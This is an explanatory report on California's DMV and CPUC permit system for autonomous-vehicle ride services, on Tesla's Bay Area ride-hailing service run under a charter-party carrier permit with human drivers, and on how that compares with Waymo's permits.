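# Tesla's California ride-hailing service and its autonomous-vehicle permit status

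## The permits California requires for paid rides, with and without a driver

Tesla has sold rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area since July 2025. The cars run the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with a person at the wheel. Tesla runs the service under a charter-party carrier permit, the kind a limousine company holds, rather than any of the permits California issues for rides in autonomous vehicles. Two state agencies run the system that determines what that permit covers and what Tesla would need before it could take the person out of the driver's seat.

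### Two regulators

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous vehicle (AV) may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry passengers for pay, decides whether a company may put passengers in it.

The DMV judges whether the cars can operate safely. The CPUC checks that the company holds the right DMV permit, then focuses on the passengers. CPUC staff described this division in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), an August 14 letter approving an expansion by the driverless taxi company Waymo. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolley tracks, and the staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road.

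According to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, the draft of an August 2025 order that opened a review of its AV rules, a manufacturer first gets a DMV permit and then applies to the CPUC if it wants to carry passengers. If the DMV later suspends the permit, the matching CPUC authority lapses automatically. The DMV suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023, and Cruise later withdrew its AV service from California.

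### What counts as an autonomous vehicle

A company needs California's AV permits only if its cars meet the state's definition of an AV. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* currently defines an AV as a vehicle with an automated driving system that can run "without the active physical control or monitoring by a natural person" within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather for which its maker designed the system. Under the same definition, an AV is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5 on the scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

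| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | AV in California? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Supervises the whole time | No | Ford BlueCruise |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Stays in the driver's seat, ready to take over when prompted | Yes | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Drives itself anywhere within its operational design domain | Nothing; the seat can be empty | Yes | Waymo |

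(Level 5 is Level 4 without the limits on where and when.)

Legally, then, a car counts as an AV starting at Level 3, and the distinction depends more on whether a human must supervise the car than on whether it steers itself. A Level 2 car might handle every turn of a trip and still not be an AV, because it is designed to have a human watching throughout. The CPUC therefore concluded in its 2025 draft order that Level 2 vehicles are neither eligible for a DMV AV permit nor required to seek one, and that the CPUC's own AV permits don't apply to them either, because those depend on the DMV's.

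Under the DMV's rules, a car can be an autonomous test vehicle whether or not someone is sitting in it to monitor it and take over. A Level 4 prototype is therefore an AV even with a safety driver, who supervises the software and can intervene. A Level 2 car is not an AV, even though its driver appears to do the same job.

The DMV may use any relevant information, not just the manufacturer's label, to decide whether a car counts as autonomous. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage as examples to make this clear. The phrase about a design "goal" could also matter. Read broadly, it might cover a car that its maker calls Level 2 while working toward Level 4. But the first part of the definition still requires that the car be capable of driving unmonitored, which favors a narrower reading.

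### The DMV's three permits

The California DMV announced the adoption of its current autonomous-vehicle rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in others. A manufacturer moves from testing with a driver to driverless testing and then to commercial deployment, and must complete a minimum test mileage before each move.

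A company starts with a Drivered Testing Permit. Before applying, it must test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the places where it plans to operate them. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The application costs $3,600 for up to ten cars and twenty drivers, and must describe the company's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The test drivers work for the company or on its behalf. Each needs three years with a valid license, no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in that time, and ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence. The company must train them and give the DMV an outline of the course.

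Members of the public may ride in these test cars, but the California DMV bars the manufacturer from charging them or receiving compensation for the ride, so a sponsor could not pay the manufacturer for it either.

To test with an empty driver's seat, the company needs a Driverless Testing Permit. It must first drive 50,000 autonomous miles (10,000 for low-speed vehicles) under the drivered permit, on public roads throughout the operational design domain. It must also give the DMV a record of those miles, including collisions, hard braking and failures of the driving system, and certify that the car meets Level 4 or 5 and either complies with federal vehicle safety standards or has an exemption.

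Many of the other conditions address the lack of anyone in the car to talk to. The manufacturer must maintain a monitored communications link, notify local authorities before testing, and publish a plan that tells police and firefighters how to approach, disable and move the vehicle. For applications since July 1, 2026, it must also certify that remote staff will answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. The ban on fares still applies, and the manufacturer must keep its drivered permit valid alongside the new one.

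A company needs a Deployment Permit to charge passengers for rides in an autonomous vehicle, because the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* counts carrying passengers for a fee as deployment. The applicant needs 50,000 test miles under the drivered permit if the car needs someone in the driver's seat, or under the driverless permit if it does not. For a driverless service, these miles are in addition to the earlier 50,000, so the law firm Covington (2026) gives a total of at least 100,000 miles for a light-duty AV.

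The company also submits a safety case at this stage. It certifies that the car cannot drive itself outside the stated operational design domain, that the car records at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and that the company has concluded from its own tests that the cars are safe. The DMV approves a complete application if it is satisfied that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Covington notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", so the required mileage is a minimum and the DMV has considerable discretion over whether to approve a company that meets it.

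A Deployment Permit has no expiry date, though the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke it. A company that wants to add new territory must first amend the permit, which requires at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. The permit removes only the DMV's ban on charging fares. Under the department's rules, a testing or deployment permit does not replace any other license the business may need, and a ride service also needs one from the CPUC.

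### The carrier permit, and how Uber's differs

The basic CPUC license is the charter-party carrier (TCP) permit. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a CPUC commissioner's proposed decision dated September 4, 2026, quotes the statutory definition of such a carrier as "every person engaged in the transportation of persons by motor vehicle for compensation", subject to some exclusions. In practice the permit is for prearranged rides, and by itself it covers only cars that humans drive.

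The carrier must own or lease its vehicles, register them commercially and list them with the CPUC. It must put them through a 19-point inspection and keep the records. It renews the permit every three years.

Uber and Lyft run their main services under a different permit, for transportation network companies (TNCs), a category the CPUC created in 2013 with decision D.13-09-045. A TNC uses an app to match passengers with drivers who use their own cars, whereas under a TCP permit one company is responsible for the fleet. Uber also uses TCP carriers for its premium service, Uber Black.

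The CPUC authorizes AV rides through the charter-party (TCP) framework. When a San Diego taxi committee protested against what it called "autonomous TNC service" in 2026, CPUC staff corrected the term in a footnote. The TCP framework also fit existing services, because as of August 2025 every company with CPUC permission to carry passengers in AVs made, owned and operated its own fleet. The CPUC had no specific rules for a TNC that dispatched AVs belonging to private owners, and it was asking whether such a service would need a new kind of permit.

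### Four authorizations on top of the carrier permit

A TCP holder that wants to carry passengers in an AV needs one of four further authorizations from the CPUC, which fall under its pilot and deployment programs. Decision D.18-05-043 set up the pilot programs in May 2018. Decision D.20-11-046 set up the deployment programs in November 2020, and the CPUC modified that decision in 2021 with D.21-05-017.

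| CPUC authorization | Decision | Safety driver in the car? | Fares? | DMV permit it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | D.18-05-043 | Yes | No | Drivered testing |
| Driverless pilot | D.18-05-043 | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered deployment | D.20-11-046 | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | D.20-11-046 | No | Yes | Deployment |

A deployment permit gives a company the right to charge passengers, whether or not the car has a driver. A company running driverless cars under a pilot permit cannot charge for rides, while one with a deployment permit can charge full fares even with a safety driver in every car. A company can also hold several authorizations at once. An undated copy of the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo for all four authorizations.

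New entrants must give the CPUC a 30-day attestation. Baker traces this requirement to the 2018 decision, in which the Commission wanted a fleet to gain experience on California roads before carrying passengers.

Driverless deployment carries the heaviest requirements. The carrier must insure its AVs and write a Passenger Safety Plan, which covers what a human driver would otherwise handle. In the plan, it must explain how it will respond to hostile people inside or outside the car, how passengers will find the right vehicle and get out of it safely, how they can reach someone during the ride, and how all of this will work for people with disabilities. To offer shared rides, it must also plan for assault and harassment between strangers.

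The carrier submits the plan to the CPUC in a Tier 3 advice letter. Staff review the filing and draft a resolution, which the commissioners vote on. Later changes that materially affect the plan go through a Tier 2 letter, which staff can approve themselves.

Outsiders may protest either kind of letter within 20 days, but only on limited grounds, such as material errors in the filing or a violation of a Commission order. Protesters cannot reopen policy the Commission has already settled, so CPUC staff set aside San Diego's arguments about taxi jobs and local control.

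### From first application to first fare

Suppose a new company has built an electric sedan and wants to sell driverless rides around San Jose. It tests the car on a closed course, arranges its $5 million of coverage, trains its drivers and applies to the DMV for a Drivered Testing Permit. The DMV has ten business days to tell the company whether its application is complete, and then begins reviewing the substance.

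Once it has the permit, the company starts on its first 50,000 miles. Ten cars each covering 100 autonomous miles a day would finish in 50 days. To carry the public in the meantime, the company can apply to the CPUC for a TCP permit and drivered pilot authority, make its 30-day attestation, and offer free rides.

The company next needs a Driverless Testing Permit and must drive another 50,000 test miles, this time with the driver's seat empty. At the same pace, that takes 50 more days. The company can again carry passengers for free, now under a driverless pilot. It then applies to the DMV for a Deployment Permit. The DMV has 30 business days to say whether the application is complete, and it cannot approve a driverless application until 30 days after giving public notice. The DMV's basic application fees for all three permits total $10,475, which is very little compared with the cost of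 the cars.

The company still cannot charge for rides until the CPUC's commissioners approve its Tier 3 advice letter, which must include its Passenger Safety Plan and a map of the area the DMV approved. It also needs a TCP permit, if it does not already have one. Getting the CPUC's approval can take longer than the driving. Waymo filed its letter on December 12, 2022, and the commissioners approved it on August 10, 2023, almost eight months later. Waymo completed the process before the DMV's 2026 mileage minimums existed, so its dates are an imperfect guide for a newcomer.

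## What Tesla's Bay Area service is and what its permit allows

Tesla went through a shorter permit process than Waymo did before its first paid ride in the Bay Area. It applied for an ordinary charter-party carrier (TCP) permit in November 2024, received it in March 2025, and opened rides to selected members of the public at the end of July 2025. It did not need the autonomous-vehicle permits because it kept a human driver in every car, and it must keep doing so as long as it relies on the TCP permit alone.

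### From employee rides to a carrier permit

The service began with Tesla employees in the Bay Area, who during 2024 could call a car through an app Tesla had developed, with a safety driver at the wheel. Claims Journal's *Tesla a Step Closer to Ride-Hailing With California Permit* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors about these rides late that year.

Bloomberg revealed the permit application in February 2025. A CPUC spokesperson would confirm only that it was "pending and not yet public", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Targets Waymo, Uber in California Ride-Hail Bid*. Tesla had also discussed driver's license information and drug testing with state officials, and Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, took this to mean that the company planned to use human drivers, at least at first.

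The CPUC granted the permit on March 18, 2025. The nonprofit news outlet CalMatters reported that Tesla's application described an "initial" use in which Tesla staff would drive other employees on prearranged trips in company cars. Tesla planned to carry members of the public later.

CalMatters added that the permit did not let Tesla run a ride-hailing service like Uber or Lyft. That was correct under the permit categories, but a rider might hardly notice the difference, because a charter-party carrier can also take bookings through an app. Sam Abuelsamid, an auto industry analyst, told CalMatters that the only reasonable explanation he could find was that Tesla wanted to test ride-hailing software. Tesla was preparing to carry members of the public four months later.

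### The July 2025 notice and the CPUC's reply

On July 24, 2025, Tesla notified the CPUC that it would extend its service to employees' friends and relatives and to some members of the public. It would also expand the service area to cover the whole Bay Area, from Sausalito and Berkeley down to Los Gatos. The next morning, Business Insider reported on a company memo about starting robotaxi rides that weekend.

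The CPUC responded the same day with a statement, which Fuentes, Pena and Behle (2025), in *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, published in full for the San Francisco television station ABC7. It made these points:

- A TCP permit and an AV permit are separate authorizations. Tesla held the first and none of the CPUC's AV authorizations.
- Under the TCP permit, a human driver may carry the public in a "traditional vehicle (not an AV)".
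- Tesla had no approval to carry passengers in AVs, whether or not they paid and whether or not the car had a driver. It had not applied for any.
- Without a Drivered Pilot permit, Tesla could not use an AV for passenger service even with a driver in it.
- Tesla could go ahead with the expansion it had announced the day before, in non-autonomous vehicles.

Under this permit, Tesla could not carry the public in a Level 4 prototype, even if the same employee were behind the wheel and the ride were free.

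The phrase "traditional vehicle" was less clear. The CPUC was contrasting traditional cars with AVs, and a car with Level 2 driver assistance is not an AV. But Fuentes and colleagues wrote that the statement left some uncertainty about what riders could expect, and a reader might have concluded that the driver would have to switch the software off.

Earlier that week Musk had told investors, "We are getting the regulatory permission to launch in the Bay Area", and named Nevada, Arizona and Florida in the same sentence. His remark is hard to reconcile with the CPUC's account, because Tesla had not asked the CPUC for permission to offer rides in autonomous vehicles and had held the permit for rides with human drivers since March. The CPUC repeated to Reuters that the permit did not let Tesla run its vehicles autonomously (Roy and Kirkham, 2025, *Tesla plans to expand chartered transport service,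 California regulator says*).

Tesla launched the service just after midnight on July 31, announcing in a post that "invites to our Bay Area ride-hailing service are going out now" (Yardbarker, 2025). The announcement did not use the word "robotaxi", which Insurance Journal highlighted in its headline, *No Mention of Robotaxi as Tesla Launches Ride-Hailing in San Francisco* (2025). Riders still booked through Tesla's Robotaxi app. *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Bay Area with drivers* (Fuentes, 2025) reported that riders at first needed an invitation and that a driver sat behind the wheel while the software was in use.

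### How a ride works

Most of what is publicly known about the rides comes from Tesla's filings in the CPUC's review of its AV rules. In comments dated October 31, 2025, Tesla (2025) said that customers first download the app and review the terms of service, rider rules and privacy notice. At sign-up, before customers book a car, Tesla tells those in California through the app that it will use FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system, for their ride. Tesla pointed out that because rides must be prearranged, a carrier can inform passengers before they get in.

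The car arrives with a driver in the driver's seat. CalMatters described the drivers as Tesla employees when the CPUC granted the permit. According to Particle's *Tesla Starts Driverless Employee Rides in Austin*, a news aggregator's summary, later recruiting posters and job listings advertised "AI operator" jobs to factory and sales staff, paying about $25 to $30 an hour and requiring a screening that included a test drive with FSD. Tesla told the CPUC that its drivers complete classroom and behind-the-wheel training before operating a car in the service, and that it audits their driving afterward.

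A passenger can ask the driver at the start of the trip to drive manually, and Tesla says the driver "should respect that request". Otherwise, the driver decides when to turn FSD (Supervised) on and off and does not need to ask the passenger again.

With the system on, the car controls steering and speed, but the driver must be ready to take over even without a warning from the system. The car also monitors the driver and issues visual, audible or vibrating alerts. If the driver still does not show enough attention, the software shuts off and stays off for the rest of the drive.

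Tesla also has staff who can talk to passengers remotely. According to a January 30, 2026, filing (Tesla, 2026), the car opens a two-way call when it detects a collision or similar incident, so that staff can tell the passenger how to get out if the driver can't do so. Passengers can also reach support through a button on the car's screen or in the app. Tesla employs separate remote operators in the Bay Area. In a February 13 filing, Tesla (2026) described them only as support for its service in Austin, Texas, but some coverage of the filing treated them as part of the Bay Area service.

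The permit lets Tesla charge for all this, and it does. Its CPUC filings do not give the fares.

During a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections, while Tesla reported that it completed every ride that day without interruption. Tesla credited its software, which is designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. But each Tesla also had a person who could drive through the intersection if the software failed to proceed, and Tesla did not report how often drivers took over. The episode is therefore good evidence that the service as a whole can cope with a blackout, but much weaker evidence of what the software would have done alone.

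### Why the law treats it as a chauffeured trip

The CPUC regards the person behind the wheel as an ordinary driver. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* (2026) covers a podcast interview with Pat Tsen, the commission's deputy executive director for consumer policy, transportation and enforcement. When the host described taking a paid Tesla "robotaxi" ride in San Francisco, Tsen replied that Tesla was not running an AV service and held the type of permit a limousine company would get. "That is not a safety driver," Tsen said of the person in the front seat, and compared the service to an Uber driver using FSD (Supervised).

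Tesla's terminology is less consistent. In its January 2026 filing, it told the CPUC that it conducts all rides under the permit "with a safety driver in the driver's seat". The term "safety driver" has no legal effect here, because the driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible for the driving, however little that person steers on a given trip.

Tesla bases its position on a passage of the California Vehicle Code, which it quoted in a reply filed on November 17, 2025 (Tesla, 2025). The passage excludes cars with driver-assistance features from the definition of an AV if those features cannot drive the car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". It lists features such as adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping, along with "other similar systems". FSD (Supervised) does far more than keep a car in its lane, so Tesla's argument depends mostly on the condition about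 human monitoring. Tesla classes its system as Level 2, which means a human must monitor it, and Tsen described it the same way.

The permit therefore covers both trips on which the driver never turns the software on and trips on which the software does nearly all the driving while the driver supervises. The CPUC has not limited how much of the driving the software may do.

Tesla also has the same duties as any other charter carrier. Each car must pass an inspection before it enters service and again every 12 months or 50,000 miles. Drivers must fill out a daily inspection report covering items such as the brakes, steering and mirrors. The permit should come up for renewal around March 2028.

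### Size and crash record

Tsen confirmed that Tesla does not have to file the detailed trip reports that the CPUC collects from AV operators and publishes each quarter. The available figures come instead from Tesla's filings and the CPUC's answers to reporters, and most date from 2025.

At launch, the service area ran from north of the Golden Gate Bridge to south of San Jose, and by late 2026 it covered about 1,100 square miles.

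In August 2025, Tesla had 28 cars and 128 drivers registered with the CPUC for the service. By December it had 1,655 cars and 798 drivers, according to CPUC figures obtained by Business Insider and quoted in Briefly's *Tesla has registered more than 1,000 new vehicles for its 'Robotaxi' fleet*. The CPUC cautioned that the car count was the number approved for use, not the number Tesla was operating. The driver count gives a better idea of the service's capacity because every car needs a driver. Tesla could have had at most 798 cars carrying passengers at once, and fewer in practice because drivers work in shifts.

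Tesla reported in its October 2025 filing that it had completed more than 40,000 rides in California. If nearly all of them came after the July 31 launch, the service averaged roughly 430 rides a day. Drivers used FSD (Supervised) "at some point" on almost 100% of the rides. The software is therefore a routine part of the service, but a ride would count even if the system drove for only one block. Tesla did not publish the miles driven or the number of times drivers intervened, and it did not update the ride total in its January and February 2026 filings.

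By the end of October 2025, Tesla had reported three crashes involving cars in the service to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist. In the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind as it slowed, once for a yellow light and once for the car ahead. Tesla concluded that its software had not caused any of the crashes, and said it had received no notice of an incident involving injury, death or major property damage.

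Those descriptions don't point to an obvious software failure, but Tesla wrote them, and there may have been more than three crashes. In its November reply, Tesla described the federal reports as a source on Level 2 crashes that involve a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist, so minor collisions might not appear in them.

The service's early record, with three crashes, is also too short to show whether it is safer or more dangerous than an ordinary chauffeured ride. Tesla told the CPUC that drivers using its Autopilot technology, which includes FSD (Supervised), had one crash per 6.36 million miles, against a national average of about one per 702,000. The first figure is not specific to the ride service, for which Tesla gave no mileage. If the average ride was ten miles, the first 40,000 rides would total 400,000 miles, too few to expect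 even one crash at the national rate Tesla cited. Three would look high by comparison, but the two counts define a crash differently, and with numbers this small, a couple of rear-end collisions can change the result completely.

As of November 2026, Tesla was running cars without anyone at the wheel in Texas and Florida, but its Bay Area service still had a driver in every car.

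## What Tesla has applied for, compared with Waymo's permits

Tesla holds two California permits relevant to its ride service. It has had a DMV permit to test autonomous vehicles with a driver since 2014, and it received a charter-party carrier (TCP) permit in March 2025. Each time state officials have commented, most recently in February 2026, they have said that Tesla had not applied for any other permits. The DMV's lists from the fall of 2026 show no new permit for Tesla. Waymo holds all the permits Tesla lacks.

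### The application record

While Tesla's TCP application was pending in early 2025, a DMV spokesperson said the company had not applied for a driverless testing or deployment permit, Transport Topics reported. The DMV repeated this in a July 2025 statement, which Fuentes and colleagues published alongside one from the CPUC. The DMV added that its officials had recently met with Tesla about AV testing in California.

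Seven months after that meeting, Tesla still had not applied for any additional permits, according to a DMV spokesperson cited in The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (February 26, 2026).

The department's own lists are the best evidence for the months since then. As of October 23, 2026, the California DMV (2026) listed Tesla Robotaxi LLC among 26 companies with drivered testing permits. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed the company as "Tesla", so the permit now appears under the subsidiary that handles Tesla's robotaxi applications elsewhere. As of November 5, 2026, Tesla was not among the six companies that could test without a driver or the four that could deploy.

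These lists cover permits the DMV has granted and leave out pending applications, so they cannot rule out a filing since February.

The CPUC's clearest statement is still the one from July 25, 2025, when it said Tesla held none of its AV authorizations and had not applied for any. Three of the four authorizations require a DMV permit for driverless testing or deployment. The DMV lists show that Tesla had neither permit on November 5, 2026, so it could not have been eligible for those three then. Its existing DMV permit would support only a drivered pilot, in which it could not charge fares.

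| Permit | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC charter-party carrier (TCP) | Held since March 18, 2025 | Held |
| DMV drivered testing | Held since 2014; listed October 23, 2026 | Held; listed October 23, 2026 |
| DMV driverless testing | Not held November 5, 2026; no application as of February 2026 | Held; listed November 5, 2026 |
| DMV deployment | Not held November 5, 2026; no application as of February 2026 | Held; listed November 5, 2026 |
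| CPUC drivered pilot | Not held and no application as of July 25, 2025 | Held (undated CPUC list) |
| CPUC driverless pilot | Not held and no application as of July 25, 2025 | Held (undated CPUC list) |
| CPUC drivered deployment | Not held and no application as of July 25, 2025 | Held (undated CPUC list) |
| CPUC driverless deployment | Not held and no application as of July 25, 2025 | Held since August 10, 2023; expanded August 14, 2026 |

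### Test miles

Tesla must log 50,000 autonomous miles on California roads with a driver before it can apply to test without one. CBT News, citing DMV records and a state spokesperson, put Tesla's total since 2016 at 562 miles, about 1% of that requirement. Tesla drove all of them by the end of 2019 and reported zero miles for every year from 2020 through 2025. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) contrasted this record with Elon Musk's repeated statements that a driverless service in the state was months away.

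Other companies tested heavily over the same period. Permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles in the twelve months to November 30, 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

Tesla's paid Bay Area rides did not count toward the 50,000 test miles California requires, because only autonomous driving counts as AV testing and FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. Its driverless miles in other states don't count either, because the 50,000 miles must be driven in California. By October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 3.3 million miles without a supervisor in those other states, 66 times the California minimum.

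Tesla could meet the 50,000-mile requirement quickly. A hundred cars each driving 100 autonomous miles a day would cover that distance in five days, though the miles must be spread throughout the area and conditions in which Tesla wants to operate. Tesla had far more than a hundred cars registered for the Bay Area service by December 2025, and losing a few weeks of fares from a hundred of them would cost it little.

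The DMV published its latest annual figures in February, so Tesla's mileage for the year to November 2026 will probably not be public until early 2027. Tesla could have resumed testing this year without that mileage appearing in the published totals.

### How Waymo expanded

Waymo's first approval for paid driverless rides, in August 2023, covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. To add territory it has had to go through both agencies each time. The DMV approves the larger operational design domain, and then the CPUC reviews a revised Passenger Safety Plan. The CPUC set out the dates in its August 2026 letter:

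| Area | DMV approval | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, part of San Mateo County | Before the CPUC filing | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| Further parts of the Peninsula, San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 |

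The CPUC took 42 days to review Waymo's 2024 expansion, 54 days for the 2025 one, and 198 days for the latest. Two San Diego organizations protested that plan, and in May the CPUC's staff asked Waymo for more information about how it kept children from riding alone and protected passengers during major disruptions. Waymo described its age requirements for accounts, how it detects minors in the car, and its incident response teams. The staff then approved the plan and a new vehicle, the Ojai.

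*Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's approval covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo planned to open these areas gradually, focusing first on San Diego.

By comparison, the CPUC cleared Tesla's July 2025 expansion across the Bay Area, with human drivers, one day after Tesla gave notice.

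### The freeway order

An AV permit also lets the DMV limit how a company operates after the permit is issued. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California by restricting the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The order followed two incidents in the Bay Area. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo appeared to try to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break to slow or hold back the traffic behind them (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

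The DMV's main reason was that Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. A spokesperson told KQED that this made Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo cars had entered such zones on May 18, and the DMV said they continued to do so despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed.

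Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reported that Waymo had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But a fleet with a low average crash rate can still have a specific, recurring fault, and the DMV did not have to wait for that fault to hurt someone before acting.

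As of November 19, the order was still in force. The DMV will lift it when Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California. It was still carrying passengers on surface streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

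The DMV could not take Tesla's Bay Area cars off freeways in the same way, because they do not operate under an AV permit. If one drove into a construction zone, the human driver would be responsible.

### An airport pickup

Suppose a passenger lands at San Francisco International Airport and wants a ride to Palo Alto.

Under its TCP permit, Tesla needs the airport's authorization, as any charter-party carrier does under the CPUC's general rules. With that authorization, an employee can drive to the terminal and pick up passengers. Tesla does not need to send the CPUC a separate airport filing.

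A company with driverless deployment authority needs the airport's consent too, and its DMV-approved domain must include the airport's roads. Before it begins service, it must also attest to CPUC staff that the airport has authorized it, and the staff post the attestation online. Under the November order, a Waymo car would have to take surface streets all the way to Palo Alto. A company with only a driverless pilot permit cannot pick up the passenger, even for free, because the CPUC's existing rules exclude airports from that program.

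Baker's proposed decision of September 2026 would change several of these rules:

- **Drivered pilot and drivered deployment:** the carrier would send CPUC staff the airport's written permission and could start as soon as it had done so.
- **Driverless pilot:** the CPUC would lift the ban. For its first airport, the carrier would submit written permission, evidence that its DMV-approved domain covers the airport, and an updated Passenger Safety Plan. It would then wait for written approval from the staff.
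- **Driverless deployment:** the carrier would submit the same three items, with the updated safety plan in an advice letter. Companies already serving an airport could continue, but would have 30 days to file the plan.

Tesla supported opening airports to driverless pilot programs, but opposed posting airport approvals publicly and collecting new data on airport trips. San Francisco International Airport wanted written consent to be mandatory and public, and the proposal adopts that position.

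The commissioners could vote on the proposal on October 8, 2026, at the earliest, and it has no legal effect unless they approve it. It is unclear whether they have approved it, or whether they changed the airport rules first. The changes would not affect Tesla's existing service, because they apply to carriers using AVs.

### Nevada, Texas and Florida

Tesla has applied for permission to run driverless cars in other states. It obtained a testing permit from Nevada's motor vehicle department in September 2025, then applied to the Nevada Transportation Authority to run a commercial service, according to *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026), a June report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla asked to put up to 5,000 cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, in the service's first twelve months.

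The Nevada Transportation Authority's commissioners unanimously approved Tesla's application on August 20, 2026, eleven months after Tesla got its testing permit. The authority set the limit at the 5,000 vehicles Tesla had requested, compared with 1,000 each for Waymo and a third company, Aviari (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026), published the day before the vote, gave a limit of ten cars, but the official announcement came later and should take precedence.

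The approval requires Tesla to document vehicle inspections, carry insurance, submit its fares, report crashes and get permission before changing its service area. Tesla also needs county authorization to serve the Las Vegas airport. As of early December 2026, it had not opened the Las Vegas service.

Tesla already carries passengers in Texas and Florida with nobody supervising from inside the car. It began in Austin in January 2026 and expanded to Dallas and Houston in April, to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and to Fort Worth and San Antonio in November.

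### Why the Cybercab needs an AV permit

Some of the cars in Texas are Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxis. AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) describes the Cybercab as a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla cannot use it in the Bay Area under a TCP permit alone, because that permit covers human-driven cars.

Tesla could not solve this by calling the Cybercab's software Level 2, since a Level 2 system needs a driver who can take over at any moment. The drivered testing permit doesn't seem to fit either. The California DMV's testing regulations define the driver's seat as a position from which a person can perform the driving task, and a standard Cybercab has no such position. Tesla would therefore probably have to drive its first 50,000 test miles in cars with conventional controls.

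California does not rule out such vehicles. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a vehicle without equipment for human drivers, and as of November 5, 2026, it had DMV permits for driverless testing and for deployment. The CPUC exempted Zoox from parts of its vehicle inspection that covered items such as windshield wipers, mirrors and a speedometer. Under Baker's proposal, companies would not need such exemptions for equipment that state and federal law do not require.

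Tesla might also face a federal problem, because California's driverless testing permit requires vehicles to comply with federal safety standards or have an exemption. Tesla has certified that the Cybercab complies, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an audit of that certification in September 2026.

### Why Tesla hasn't applied

Musk has tended to present regulatory approval as what Tesla is waiting for, but the California DMV had no application from Tesla to approve. In July 2025 he predicted that Tesla's autonomous ride-hailing could reach half the U.S. population by the end of the year, subject to approvals. He also said that Tesla was being "very cautious" about expansion, which comes closer to explaining the lack of an application, although he was speaking about the service in general.

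Scott Moura, a transportation researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fuentes and colleagues that California's permit process was very involved. He thought the key question was whether a company could "demonstrate a better safety record than human driving". The DMV formally requires that the vehicle not pose an unreasonable risk, but Moura's description suggests how much evidence a company might want before applying.

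The remaining explanations are inferences. One is that Tesla's software isn't ready for the Bay Area without a driver. Its service there covers about 1,100 square miles, compared with about 690 in Austin and 26 in Orlando, so removing the drivers across the whole area would be a much bigger step than its Florida launches. Tesla has no recent autonomous test miles in California, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the software is ready.

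Another possibility is that Tesla wants to avoid disclosure. It told the CPUC that operational design domains contain trade secrets and companies should not be required to publish them. The DMV already posts the approved locations, hours, weather conditions and speeds for driverless permit holders. But Tesla accepted crash reporting and continuing oversight in Nevada, so a general reluctance to be regulated cannot be the whole explanation.

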